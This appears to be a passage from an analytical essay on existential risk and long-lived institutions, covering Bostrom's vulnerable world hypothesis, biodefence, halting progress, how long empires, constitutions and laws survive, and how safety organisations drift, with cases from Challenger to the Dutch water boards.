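| Type 2a | Powerful states gain by using a devastating weapon | A world in which whoever launches nuclear missiles first is safe from retaliation |
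| Type 2b | Very many people gain by each doing a little harm | Emissions that warm the planet by 15 or 20°C |
| Type 0 | Well-meaning people overlook a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Experts have overlooked such dangers before. In 1954, American scientists expected a bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because a form of lithium they had assumed would not contribute to the explosion did. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, calculations had indicated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Those calculations were right, but if the mistake had been in them instead, the test would have ended life on Earth.

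### Preventive policing and global governance

Making people more benevolent would do little against a weapon that anyone could build. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a technology not yet invented. Suppose the number is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, and so on up to 8,000. Halving the number of willing attackers would then prevent disaster only if the number needed was between 4,000 and 8,000, which has a probability of about 8%. Bostrom's own rough figure is 5 or 10%.

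He therefore proposes two larger changes. The first is preventive policing good enough to stop practically every attempt, since police who stopped 99.9% of 8,000 attackers would still miss eight. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a necklace of cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings and alerts a human officer to anything suspicious. Bostrom calculates that if this cost $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of the world's economic output.

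The other change is global governance strong enough to stop states from using devastating weapons and to make every state police its own territory. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others. Bostrom thinks policing and governance together would protect against most vulnerabilities and make further research safe. They would help less with hidden dangers, because even well-coordinated states might run a fatal experiment without knowing the danger.

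Both remedies could help create the permanent tyranny that critics of lock-in fear. Bostrom acknowledges this and does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the danger. But waiting until a black ball appears might not work, because governments could have only days to respond and a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. Governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, but Bostrom accepts that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would carry its own risk. Requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of it might reduce that risk.

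Some critics doubt that the policing would help. In a discussion of the forum essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, its author assumes that the urn contains black balls but still rejects worldwide state surveillance as a remedy. One weakness of this remedy is that if nobody ever finds a defence against a weapon that anyone can make, near-perfect policing must continue for as long as anyone remembers the recipe or could rediscover it.

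### How many dangerous inventions are left

Bostrom's hypothesis requires only one black ball. This is enough to show that the world may need much stronger institutions, but it doesn't show that dangerous inventions will keep arriving forever. A vulnerability can also close if someone invents an affordable defence.

Humanity's chance of long-term survival depends heavily on how many dangerous technologies are left to invent. Suppose each one has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe before people learn to control it. Humanity would have a 35% chance of surviving ten of them and about a 0.003% chance of surviving a hundred. If the supply were endless and each invention remained equally dangerous, a catastrophe would be certain eventually. But if each invention were half as dangerous as the last, because people kept getting better at handling them, the chance of surviving an endless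 series would be about 81%. The sceptics' conclusion therefore requires both that dangerous inventions keep coming and that people don't improve fast enough at surviving them.

History can't settle either point. Nuclear weapons have existed for only eight decades, and no civilisation has yet lived through a long series of comparable inventions. Inventions that could not have destroyed the world are poor evidence about those that might, which limits what we can infer from Bostrom's observation that people have invented many things without destroying themselves.

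People can also influence the order in which inventions arrive. Bostrom calls this differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, for example, because slightly cheaper nuclear power isn't worth making bombs easier to build. This approach could shorten a dangerous period, but it would not help if no adequate defence were possible.

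### Whether invention will come to an end

People who expect dangerous inventions to run out usually appeal to technological maturity, which Bostrom defines as having economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum achievable. If the number of important inventions is finite, people will eventually have made nearly all of them. Transition risks would then end, leaving only state risks, such as the misuse of known weapons. MacAskill adds that progress should slow well before maturity because fewer possibilities will remain unexplored.

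Some limit seems likely over the periods that matter here. If the economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would be about 10⁸⁶ times larger, a factor greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Growth that fast must presumably stop long before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. But slow growth could still produce an occasional dangerous invention.

Progress could also stall before maturity. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical paper on predicting technological change, describes a future in which obstacles to innovation multiply faster than new ideas. This would be less reassuring than maturity, because people might have discovered a weapon but not the defence against it. The next invention, however delayed, could also be dangerous.

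Even a truly mature civilisation would not have encountered every possible danger. A virus with a genome of 30,000 letters, about the length of the Covid virus's, could have any of roughly 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ sequences, too many for any civilisation to test. A mature civilisation would therefore need defences that worked against pathogens it had never seen.

If a technologically mature civilisation had effective defences, no new weapon would ever overcome them. But Bostrom warns that destruction might still have the advantage over defence at maturity, and no later invention could change that. Maturity would therefore end the risk from new technologies without ensuring that the remaining risk was low.

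The date of technological maturity is very uncertain. MacAskill thinks AGI could take society through many of the relevant technologies within years or decades, but he gives no date for reaching maturity. If he is right, a long series of dangerous inventions might end fairly soon, but people would have very little time to prepare for each one.

A reader called riceissa suggested in a comment on Aschenbrenner's forum post that faster progress just draws the same balls from the urn sooner. This is true if the danger of each invention doesn't depend on when it arrives. But as AI does more of the research, discoveries may speed up more than the construction and politics that many defences require. Suppose that at the present pace researchers would design a defence in 10 years and a weapon in 20, and that installing the defence would take another 15. The world would be unprotected for 5 years.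 If AI made research ten times faster but installation no faster, the weapon would arrive after 2 years and the finished defence after 16, leaving the world unprotected for 14. If AI also made installation ten times faster, the gap would shrink to six months.

Agreements between governments may be the hardest defence to speed up. Bostrom notes that a single reluctant country can delay a treaty for decades, and that others may change their minds in the meantime. Faster research therefore makes it more important to build defences that don't depend on a treaty.

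### Attack and defence in biology

Engineered pathogens are a good test of whether defence can keep up, because the means of attack and defence are both improving quickly. Bostrom imagines a technology that would let five moderately skilled people make a disease in a year that could kill billions. If a nuclear bomb took the same effort, most cities might survive, since each attack would destroy only one. But a single group that made the disease could bring down civilisation, and Bostrom thinks this would probably happen within a few years. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought biological weapons, so the motive already exists.

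Attackers benefit as tools become cheaper and knowledge spreads. Machines that make DNA to order could let amateurs do work that once required a professional laboratory. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone, so that nobody else needs to own such a machine. The United States already vets people who work with dangerous pathogens. Bostrom objects that rules like these differ between countries, so an attacker can look for the laxest, and that they focus on samples of microbes when information and technology are increasingly the greater worry.

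Defenders have an advantage because several partial measures can together stop an outbreak. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If clean indoor air prevents half of those infections, and early detection prevents 40% of the rest by letting people isolate, each case leads to 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 new ones, and the outbreak dies out. If each person would normally infect six others, the same measures still allow 1.8 new infections per case, and the disease keeps spreading.

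Vaccines could then help if there were enough time. Scientists published the Covid virus's genome in January 2020, and regulators in several countries authorised the first fully tested vaccines that December. An outbreak that starts with 1,000 cases and doubles every week would reach everyone on Earth in about 23 weeks if nothing slowed it. Detecting it at 1,000 cases instead of 100,000 would gain less than seven weeks. If clean air slowed the doubling time to two weeks, the outbreak would take about 46 weeks to reach everyone, roughly as long as it took to develop and authorise the first Covid vaccines. People would still need time to manufacture and distribute the doses.

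An attacker could still get round these defences by releasing several diseases at once, or one that doesn't spread through the air. Better detection would also do little against an infection that spread widely before anyone looked for it.

Recent evidence suggests that attackers are gaining ground. Ord has warned that language models may help more people make dangerous pathogens, while spending on biodefence has been disappointing. Knowledge can reach a new attacker in minutes, whereas defenders have to install air filters one building at a time. But this mainly suggests that governments have been slow, not that defence is impossible. Since clean air protects people even from unfamiliar viruses, defenders could eventually gain a lasting advantage against airborne diseases. The prospects for defence look worse with nuclear weapons, and Bostrom thinks technology that protects against them may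 never be possible.

### Stopping progress deliberately

If people can't rely on inventions to run out, they could try to stop inventing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that this would be the safest course if all the risk came from developing new technology, because people would never perform the remaining dangerous experiments. But if existing technology adds any constant risk, stopping permanently makes catastrophe certain eventually. Finnveden and colleagues, by contrast, think a civilisation on Earth could stop growing and inventing altogether, which makes them especially confident that it could last for millions of years.

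The two claims are compatible, because millions of years is still a finite time. They also rest on very different assumptions about the hazard. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard stays at whatever level it had reached when progress stopped, so a halt today would preserve the danger from existing weapons. Finnveden and colleagues imagine a world in which a dominant institution already has AGI and prevents anyone else from building weapons of mass destruction. Natural disasters would remain, but Ord's estimate, which they cite, puts the existential risk from these at only about 1 in 10,000 per century.

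Estimates of the risk that would remain if progress stopped today differ widely. In the same forum discussion, Riceissa started with Ord's estimates for this century, removed AI and unforeseen dangers, and reduced the figure for engineered pandemics, which left between 0.3% and 4%. Trammell's illustrative figure was 0.8%. The table shows what each figure would mean if it never changed.

| Risk per century after progress stops | Survival after 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After 1 million years |
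|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (riceissa's upper figure) | 66% | 2% | practically 0 |
| 0.8% (Trammell's illustration) | 92% | 45% | practically 0 |
| 0.3% (riceissa's lower figure) | 97% | 74% | practically 0 |
| 0.01% (Ord's estimate of natural risk) | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |
| 0.0001% | practically 100% | 99.99% | 99% |

Stopping today could still be the safer choice for a long time. Suppose that continuing means a 20% chance of catastrophe in the next century, followed by a risk of 0.01% per century, while stopping means 0.8% per century forever. Stopping would give people a better chance of surviving any period up to about 2,800 years, and continuing would give them a better chance over longer periods. A temporary halt might do better than either if people used it to make the next century's technology safer.

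People would have to build AGI and keep it under control before they could reach the world that Finnveden and colleagues describe, and Ord considers that transition the most dangerous of all. The argument made by Finnveden and colleagues therefore supports stopping after AGI, not before it. Their argument is also mainly about whether the institution would survive. They say that pandemics would not threaten an AI civilisation, chiefly because it would not run on biological bodies. They also expect future technology to control pandemics very well, but if it failed, the institution could outlast the people it was meant to protect.

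Bostrom considers a complete halt to new technology hardly realistic. He counts scientific ideas and new ways of organising people as technology, so enforcing a halt would mean stopping almost all inventive work everywhere. He also thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe, since people might live safely for millions of years and still never achieve most of what they could have. A ban on a few especially dangerous kinds of research would avoid that loss, but someone would have to recognise the danger before anyone made the discovery.

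## How long states, constitutions and other institutions have lasted

A ban on dangerous research works only while somebody enforces it. Most past states lasted a few centuries, and most constitutions don't outlive the people who wrote them. People who expect a safety institution to last for millions of years accept this record, but argue that the things that ended past institutions could disappear.

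### States and empires

In 2011 Samuel Arbesman analysed the lifespans of 41 empires that existed between 3000 BC and AD 600. They lasted about 220 years on average, and an empire that had reached age 200 was as likely to end soon as one that had reached age 20. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the analysis with 168 empires from the past five thousand years. They lasted 298 years on average, and half lasted less than 210. If the risk of ending were the same at every age, half would be expected to last less than 207 years, which is close to the actual figure. This doesn't rule out some change in risk with age, partly because Ciliberti took the average from the same data used to test the fit, which makes the test lenient.

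By contrast, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found in *The vulnerability of aging states* that the risk of a premodern state ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its foundation and then levelled off. They applied survival analysis, a method doctors use to study the risk of death, to hundreds of states. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), the pattern appeared in two databases, one with 324 states and the other with 291 societies.

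All these results depend on what counts as the end of a state. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes the first of those databases, which has since grown to more than 440 states. An "end" may be the collapse of a whole society, Rome's change from republic to empire, or a coup that replaces one Chinese dynasty with another. Kemp left out Elam, in ancient Iran, and the Venetian Empire because their dates or statehood were too unclear. Both are among the five longest-lived empires on Ciliberti's list.

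None of these endings was an existential catastrophe, and some left most people better off. The figures therefore measure how long a government can keep performing a task, such as enforcing a weapons ban, not how long humanity can survive.

### The chance of lasting a thousand years

If empires last 298 years on average and their risk of ending is the same every year, that risk is 1/298, or about 0.34%, per year. An empire's chance of lasting a thousand years is then e^(−1000/298), or about 3.5%. Among 168 empires, we should expect about six to last that long, and Ciliberti names five. The table applies the same formula to other averages. The figure of 326 years comes from Kemp's book on the collapse of states, which Open Forum's *Goliath's curse* reviews.

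| Institution | Average life | Chance of ending in a given century | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 ancient empires | 220 years | 37% | 1.1% |
| 168 empires | 298 years | 29% | 3.5% |
| States in Kemp's book | 326 years | 26% | 4.7% |
| Needed for a 90% chance of 1,000 years | about 9,500 years | 1% | 90% |
| Needed for a 90% chance of a million years | about 9.5 million years | 0.001% | 99.99% |

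An institution would need an expected lifespan about 32 times that of the average empire to be very likely to survive a thousand years, and 32,000 times to be very likely to survive a million.

Records like these could never be long enough to show that an institution was safe for a million years. Ciliberti's empires lasted a combined 50,000 years or so. Even if none of them had ever fallen, we could rule out only a risk of collapse above about 0.6% per century, at the usual 95% standard. At 0.6% per century, an institution would have a 94% chance of lasting a thousand years and practically no chance of lasting a million. Anyone who claims to have designed a million-year institution must therefore rely on an argument about how it works.

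### Whether institutions grow safer with age

Old institutions often look safer than new ones simply because the fragile ones have already failed. But this sorting can only lower the average risk, so it can't explain why the risk to states rose over their first two centuries. If Scheffer and colleagues are right about this rise, at least some states became more fragile with age, probably by more than the averages suggest. It is harder to interpret why the risk later levelled off. Individual states may have stopped becoming more fragile, or they may have continued to while the weakest dropped out.

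Ageing makes long survival less likely even if the average lifespan stays the same. Suppose a state's annual risk of ending rises steadily from 0.1% at its foundation to 0.5% at age 200, and then stays there. The state would last about 270 years on average and have a 1% chance of reaching 1,000. With a constant risk and the same average lifespan, that chance would be 2.5%.

Scheffer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the rise, including environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality, and institutions that enrich a few people at everyone else's expense. They haven't shown which matters most. One sign of growing weakness is slower recovery from shocks. The Pueblo farming societies of the American Southwest went through crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and Resilience reports that each recovery was slower than the one before.

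If ageing comes from accumulated inequality or complexity, a safety institution might avoid it by staying small and owning little. But it would still depend on larger states for money and protection, and those states would age.

### Constitutions and laws

A constitution resembles a safety rule more closely than an empire does, because people write it down and intend it to last. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, traced 792 constitutions in independent countries since 1789. The constitutions lasted 17 years on average. Using a model, they estimated that half had ended by age 18 and only 19% reached 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives a median lifespan of 19 years.

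Constitutions tend to last longer in rich countries. The legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones found an average of 43 years for 95 constitutions in Western Europe and North America. Constitutions have not become more durable over time. Elkins and colleagues found that they lasted 21 years on average up to the First World War and 12 years since. Later constitutions were still more fragile after the researchers accounted for wars, coups and other influences.

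Constitutions may become slightly less likely to be replaced as they age. I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) quotes an estimate from the book that the risk of replacement peaks at 2.7% per year at age fifteen and falls to 2% by age fifty. These rates look too low, because at least half of all constitutions would reach age 25 if the risk never exceeded 2.7%. Even if the risk were only 2% per year after age fifty, which 19% of constitutions reach, a new constitution would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of lasting a thousand years.

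Elkins and colleagues estimate that a constitution that is easy to amend has a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that is hard to amend. Leaders who can't change an inconvenient constitution tend to replace it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to make a weapons ban unchangeable, because the rigidity that protects the ban from ordinary votes also gives people a reason to overthrow the whole system.

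Mexico's constitution of 1917 is a possible compromise, because it has been amended many times but still limits presidents to one term. Elkins and colleagues attribute this to Mexicans' respect for the document. Luck also helped. Congress loosened the limit in the 1920s so that Álvaro Obregón could return to office, but an assassin killed him before he did, and Congress restored the full limit in 1933.

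Ordinary laws can last surprisingly long. The best evidence comes from referendums in American states since 1900 that passed or failed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Chance largely decided such close votes, so the policies that narrowly failed show what would probably have happened to the others if they had failed too. A century later, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Many of the policies that failed had passed at a later attempt, mostly within a few decades.

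These laws seem to last mainly because people stop paying attention to them. Voters show little sign of changing their minds once a policy is in place, and policies that attract more interest after the vote don't last as well. A rule about laboratory ventilation might therefore last a long time because people ignore it, but they would not ignore a ban on a weapon that generals wanted.

At the same rate of loss, about a tenth of the laws would survive for a thousand years. Even that estimate is generous, because the sample includes only laws from countries that have survived. If the United States had broken up in 1950, many of these laws would have disappeared.

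### The oldest survivors

A few institutions have lasted much longer than any of these averages. The table compares what they kept with what they lost.

| Institution | Traditional date of foundation | What has lasted | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic Church | First century | The papacy, the main creeds and the sacraments | It lost its state in central Italy, and it no longer condemns all lending at interest |
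| Monte Cassino, an Italian monastery | About 529 | The site, the name and the Rule of Saint Benedict | Invaders, an earthquake and Allied bombers destroyed its buildings |
| Kongō Gumi, a Japanese builder | 578 | The name and the craft of building temples | A larger company took it over in 2006 |
| University of Bologna | 1088 | The name, and teaching for degrees | Students once hired the professors, and most of today's subjects did not exist |

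Names and broad purposes have lasted better than detailed rules. The Rule of Saint Benedict is a partial exception, since monks have followed it for almost 1,500 years. But many monasteries came to apply it loosely, and the founders of the Cistercian order left theirs in 1098 to live by it more strictly. The written text didn't prevent drift, but it let reformers see how far the monks had drifted. A safety institution could also be reformed this way, but only if the reform came before a disaster.

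States that lasted unusually long have also changed a great deal. In a University of Exeter news release, one of the researchers behind the study of ageing states calls it a "glimmer of hope" that some societies came through crises and lasted much longer, but adds that they "had to reinvent themselves". Reinvention is good for a society, but in the process the society might drop a rule that must never lapse.

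We should also expect a few very old institutions even if none has any special strength. Suppose a million firms start out, each with a 1% chance of failing every year. About 43 would still exist after a thousand years. Each of these would still have a 1% chance of failing the next year, even if its owners credited its survival to family loyalty or careful management.

We should correct for this by counting how many of the institutions that existed at some past date are left. England had more than 800 monasteries and other religious houses in 1536. By 1540 Henry VIII had closed nearly all of them, including many that had lasted for centuries. Someone who looks only at a survivor such as Monte Cassino could easily overlook these closures.

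### Whether a task can outlive the body that performs it

A safety institution doesn't have to last forever if another takes over its work, as successive dynasties did in China. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found in *Here today, gone tomorrow?* that half of all Chinese emperors' reigns between 221 BC and 1911 ended within ten years. Dynasties lasted longer, but at most about 300 years, according to Washington State University. Yet the office of emperor survived for over two thousand years, despite long periods of division, and successive dynasties chose officials by examination for most of the last 1,300 of those years.

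The next table assumes that each body lasts 298 years on average and that a successor, if there is one, takes over immediately.

| Chance that each handover succeeds | Task lasts 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no successor) | 3.5% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 90% | 71% | 3.5% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 97% | 71% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 97% | 3.5% |
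| 99.99% | 99.97% | 99.7% | 71% |

Even fairly unreliable handovers improve the chance of lasting a thousand years far more than doubling a single body's durability, which would raise its chance only to about 19%. A million years would involve more than 3,000 handovers, and nearly all the danger would come from rare failures.

Constitutions give some idea of how much of an institution survives when another replaces it. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features, such as how they arrange powers and rights. The correlation between a constitution and its replacement was 0.53, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.98 between a constitution's versions before and after a year of amendments. Replacement therefore preserves a good deal of the old document, but far less than amendment does.

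The rules that survive on paper may also differ from those followed in practice. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions after 1844, while its government stayed authoritarian, according to Elkins and colleagues. Colombia went through several changes of regime under a single constitution. The founders of a weapons ban would need to pass on the practice of inspecting laboratories, and a successor could easily copy the text without continuing the inspections.

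The timing of a handover also matters. The United Nations took over much of the League of Nations' work, and the International Labour Organization, founded alongside the League, still exists. But the League's main purpose was to prevent another world war, and the United Nations was founded only after the League had failed to do so. Replacing an institution after a disaster is good enough if people can then resume its task, but not if the disaster kills everyone.

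### Whether the causes of instability could end

Finnveden and colleagues argue in their Forethought report that past instability is only weak evidence about the future, because its main causes could end. They discuss foreign intervention, ageing and death, technological and social change, and internal rebellion, but don't claim that this list is complete.

Whether the list of causes is complete matters a great deal. Suppose several independent causes add up to the hazard of 0.34% per year that Ciliberti's empires faced. Removing half of that hazard would raise the chance of lasting a thousand years from 3.5% to 19%, and removing nine-tenths would raise it to 71%. But a 90% chance of lasting a million years would require removing about 99.997% of the hazard, so a cause too rare to appear in the historical record could still bring down an institution that had dealt with the other four.

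Foreign intervention has ended many states. The Aztec Empire, for example, lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a world government would face no foreign powers. Japan's history supports them, because the country almost completely gave up guns for generations while it was isolated, then took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

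But an invasion may merely finish off a state that is already weak. In Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), the archaeologist Tim Kohler says that droughts and catastrophes are often "just triggers", whose effect depends on what is happening inside a society. *The vulnerability of aging states* likewise treats conquest and coups as proximate causes, and gives equal importance to what helps a state withstand them. If this is right, a world government without rivals would last longer than an ordinary state, but another trigger could eventually bring it down.

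Ageing and death seem to limit rulers' time in power less than we might expect. If old age ended most reigns, emperors' risk of losing power should have risen the longer they ruled. Haywood and colleagues found that the risk stayed constant, although differences in the emperors' ages when they took power may have obscured the effect of ageing. This agrees with Sandberg's finding that ending ageing would add little to the average dictator's rule.

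Institutions can also change without a coup, as members die and people with different values replace them. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill argues that future governments or parents may be able to choose the preferences of the next generation, especially if most new minds are AI systems. No ruler has ever had that power, so the claim can't be tested against the historical record. Schools and churches have tried to pass on fixed beliefs for centuries, with mixed results.

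Technological change can favour new values or help them spread. Farming probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to grow. Finnveden and colleagues expect technology to stop changing values in this way at technological maturity, or earlier if one coalition becomes too strong for any invention to help its opponents. Until then, its effect may grow. Constitutions have become shorter-lived during two centuries of rapid invention, though faster technological change may not be the reason. AI could speed up that change further.

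Rebellions succeed either because soldiers and officials join them or because the rebels are strong enough to win anyway. In Finnveden and colleagues' account, loyal AI staff would prevent the first and overwhelming force would prevent the second. Some regimes last despite relying on human staff, since Elkins and colleagues report that over half of constitutions survive even wars and coups. But no government has ruled without human soldiers, so we can't learn from history how much more stable a government without them would be.

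The list omits the slow internal problems that Scheffer and colleagues suggest, except where they lead to rebellion. An institution with loyal staff and no rivals could still exhaust its resources or become too complicated to run. It might do so more easily, since nobody could force it to reform.

MacAskill answers the argument from history by comparing history to a roulette wheel, which is wildly unpredictable while it spins, although the ball always settles in a slot. He is right that centuries of upheaval are compatible with a permanent order later on. But a roulette ball settles because friction steadily slows it, and the record of constitutions shows no sign that politics is slowing in a similar way. MacAskill wouldn't necessarily expect it to have slowed yet, because he thinks AGI will bring the technologies that make stability possible. His case therefore depends on that forecast and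 gets little support from history.

He also suggests that the American founders may already have influenced the very distant future. Their liberal values have survived in recognisable form for about 250 years and could last far longer if the United States builds AI-run institutions based on them. That is possible, but 250 years is an ordinary lifespan for a political order. About 43% of empires lasted at least that long, according to Ciliberti's fit.

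## Whether safety institutions stay vigilant after years without disaster

A safety institution can survive for centuries and still fail if its staff stop doing the work. Inspectors who have found nothing for forty years may begin to skip the laboratories that are hardest to reach, and a government short of money may cut their budget. Neither change does visible harm at first, so nobody has an obvious reason to reverse it.

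### How success weakens safety

The best-known example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, warned that the seals might fail in cold weather and advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle took off at 36°F (2°C). It broke up 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard.

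When the sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger accident, she believed that managers had knowingly broken the rules. She learned from the documents that NASA had consistently followed its own procedures, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Engineers could examine the seals only after a shuttle returned. When they found damage, they tried to fix the cause, for example by adding heat-resistant putty, and the next shuttle came back too. NASA gradually came to see the damage as an acceptable risk. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which departures from a safety norm become ordinary practice without anyone deciding to abandon the norm.

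The safe returns were weak evidence of safety. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th, and even if every flight had carried a 3% chance of disaster, there was about an even chance that the first 24 would all go well. After the accident NASA redesigned the boosters and flew 87 more missions without losing a shuttle. Then, in 2003, foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank and damaged its wing, and seven more people died. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights without destroying a shuttle. Vaughan served on the investigation board, whose findings resembled those about Challenger, so the lesson of the first disaster had lasted about seventeen years at most.

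The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen thought this kind of drift was normal. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes people at work as moving within three limits. If they spend too much, the business fails, and if they work too hard, they can't keep going, so managers press for lower costs and workers look for easier methods. Both pressures push them towards the third limit, beyond which the work is unsafe. They feel the first two limits every day but may notice the third only when they cross it.

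On this view, preventing the mistake that sets off an accident would often only postpone the accident. Rasmussen cites the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. Separate groups had made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passenger numbers and the timetable. Each was trying to save time or money in its own area, and none could easily see how its decisions combined with the others'.

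Backup safeguards can hide a decline in vigilance, because when one fails, the others still work and nothing visible happens. Suppose a laboratory has three independent safeguards against a pathogen escaping, and each has a 2% chance per year of failing unnoticed.

| Years since the last test and repair | Chance that a given safeguard has failed | Chance that all three have failed |
|---|---|---|
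| 1 | 2% | 1 in 125,000 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 64% | 26% |
| 100 | 87% | 65% |

After fifty years, the laboratory would have lost about two of its three safeguards on average, yet it would look just as safe as when all three worked. In practice, the safeguards would probably not fail independently, since one budget cut can weaken all three.

People also get worse at noticing things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Watching for something that happens once in a thousand years is much harder.

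Rasmussen doubted two common remedies. Safety campaigns can push people back from the limit, but only while the campaigns last. A wider safety margin may achieve little, because people tend to use it up, as when drivers with better brakes drive faster. Rasmussen preferred to show people where the limit is and let them practise working near it. A ship's captain can do this by learning in a simulator how a ferry handles, but it is much harder when nobody knows where the limit is.

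### Organisations that stay reliable

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that did dangerous work for years with very few serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations, and their examples included American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station.

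Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described what such organisations have in common. Staff treat small errors as signs that something larger may be wrong, and distrust simple explanations. Managers pay close attention to front-line work. Everyone prepares to recover from surprises, and in an emergency the person who knows most makes the decision, whatever their rank. In one case, a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where an engine might have sucked it in. The officers sent airborne aircraft to bases on land until somebody found the tool, and publicly commended the sailor the next day.

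These habits counter the normalisation of deviance by making it someone's job to treat a damaged seal as bad news. But aircraft carrier crews may launch and land a hundred aircraft in a day, so carelessness soon has consequences. Most safety institutions lack such quick feedback. The researchers also chose organisations that had already succeeded, so they would have missed any with the same habits and worse luck.

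The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the theory on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found a long series of near accidents. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence of his base for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong signal, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer stopped them before they took off.

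Even good habits can fade when a danger seems to recede. In August 2007 an American bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana carrying six nuclear-armed missiles that its crew believed were unarmed, and for about 36 hours nobody noticed the warheads were missing. A Pentagon task force led by James Schlesinger later found that senior officials had paid much less attention to nuclear weapons since the end of the Cold War, even though the weapons were still as destructive.

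### The Dutch water boards

Few public bodies have guarded against one danger for as long as the Dutch water boards. Landowners first maintained their own dikes under feudal supervision. Mostert (2016), in *Between arguments, interests and expertise*, describes how specialised boards took over this supervision from the twelfth century, with powers to make rules and judge offenders. From the fifteenth century, the boards increasingly did the maintenance themselves and levied taxes to pay for it. Groups with an interest in a board's work had to contribute to its costs and received seats in proportion. The boards survived the revolution of 1795, which dissolved other public bodies, because people thought water management too important to interrupt.

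Local taxes made the boards durable but also kept them small. Just before the 1953 flood there were nearly 2,670 of them, and many could not afford specialist engineers. The polders (areas of drained land) along the coast often paid by themselves for sea dikes that also protected polders further inland. Proposals to merge boards and share the costs met resistance. Farmers feared higher charges, people who had paid extra for lightly taxed land objected to equal rates, and some board members did not want to lose their status.

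Dutch engineers knew that the dikes were too weak. Statistical work published in 1939 had shown that the country should expect much higher floods than any on record. After water breached dikes in 1943, officials at the national water agency warned that most would not withstand very high tides, according to EBSCO, but the war and then rebuilding took precedence. Many people felt safe because the dikes stood half a metre above the highest known water level. *The Disaster in the Netherlands Caused by the Storm Flood* (1953), an engineering paper, records that work on higher defences had already begun. The agency's chief engineer, Johan van Veen, repeated the warning on 29 January 1953. By the morning of 1 February, the sea had broken through at about 150 places. It flooded 136,000 hectares and killed 1,836 people.

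Before the flood, the boards drained the land every day, and farmers would soon have complained if they hadn't. Nobody gets a similar warning when a sea dike is half a metre too low, because it keeps out ordinary tides as well as a higher dike would. Frequent reminders therefore kept the boards attentive to drainage but did not make the sea dikes safer. Many dikes run by the national government also failed, so central control did not guarantee safety either.

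Even after the flood, the boards and the government argued for years about who should pay. The Delta Act of 1958 made the national government responsible for building great dams across the sea inlets. Ministers proposed to cover 75% of the cost of strengthening other coastal dikes, while the boards and parliament demanded 95%. The government did not agree to pay the full cost until the late 1960s. Meanwhile, provinces merged the boards, which numbered about 800 by 1974 and number 21 today.

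The Netherlands now relies less on memory and more on law. According to the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Stand van zaken op verschillende onderwerpen binnen het waterveiligheidsdomein* (2026), a letter to the Dutch parliament, nobody living behind the main defences should face more than a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. Stricter limits apply where a flood would kill many people or cause great economic damage. Officials must review the standards every 12 years, and all the main defences must meet them by 2050. *Deltaprogramma 2026*, the government's annual flood plan, estimates that 80% of people had the basic level of protection in 2020.

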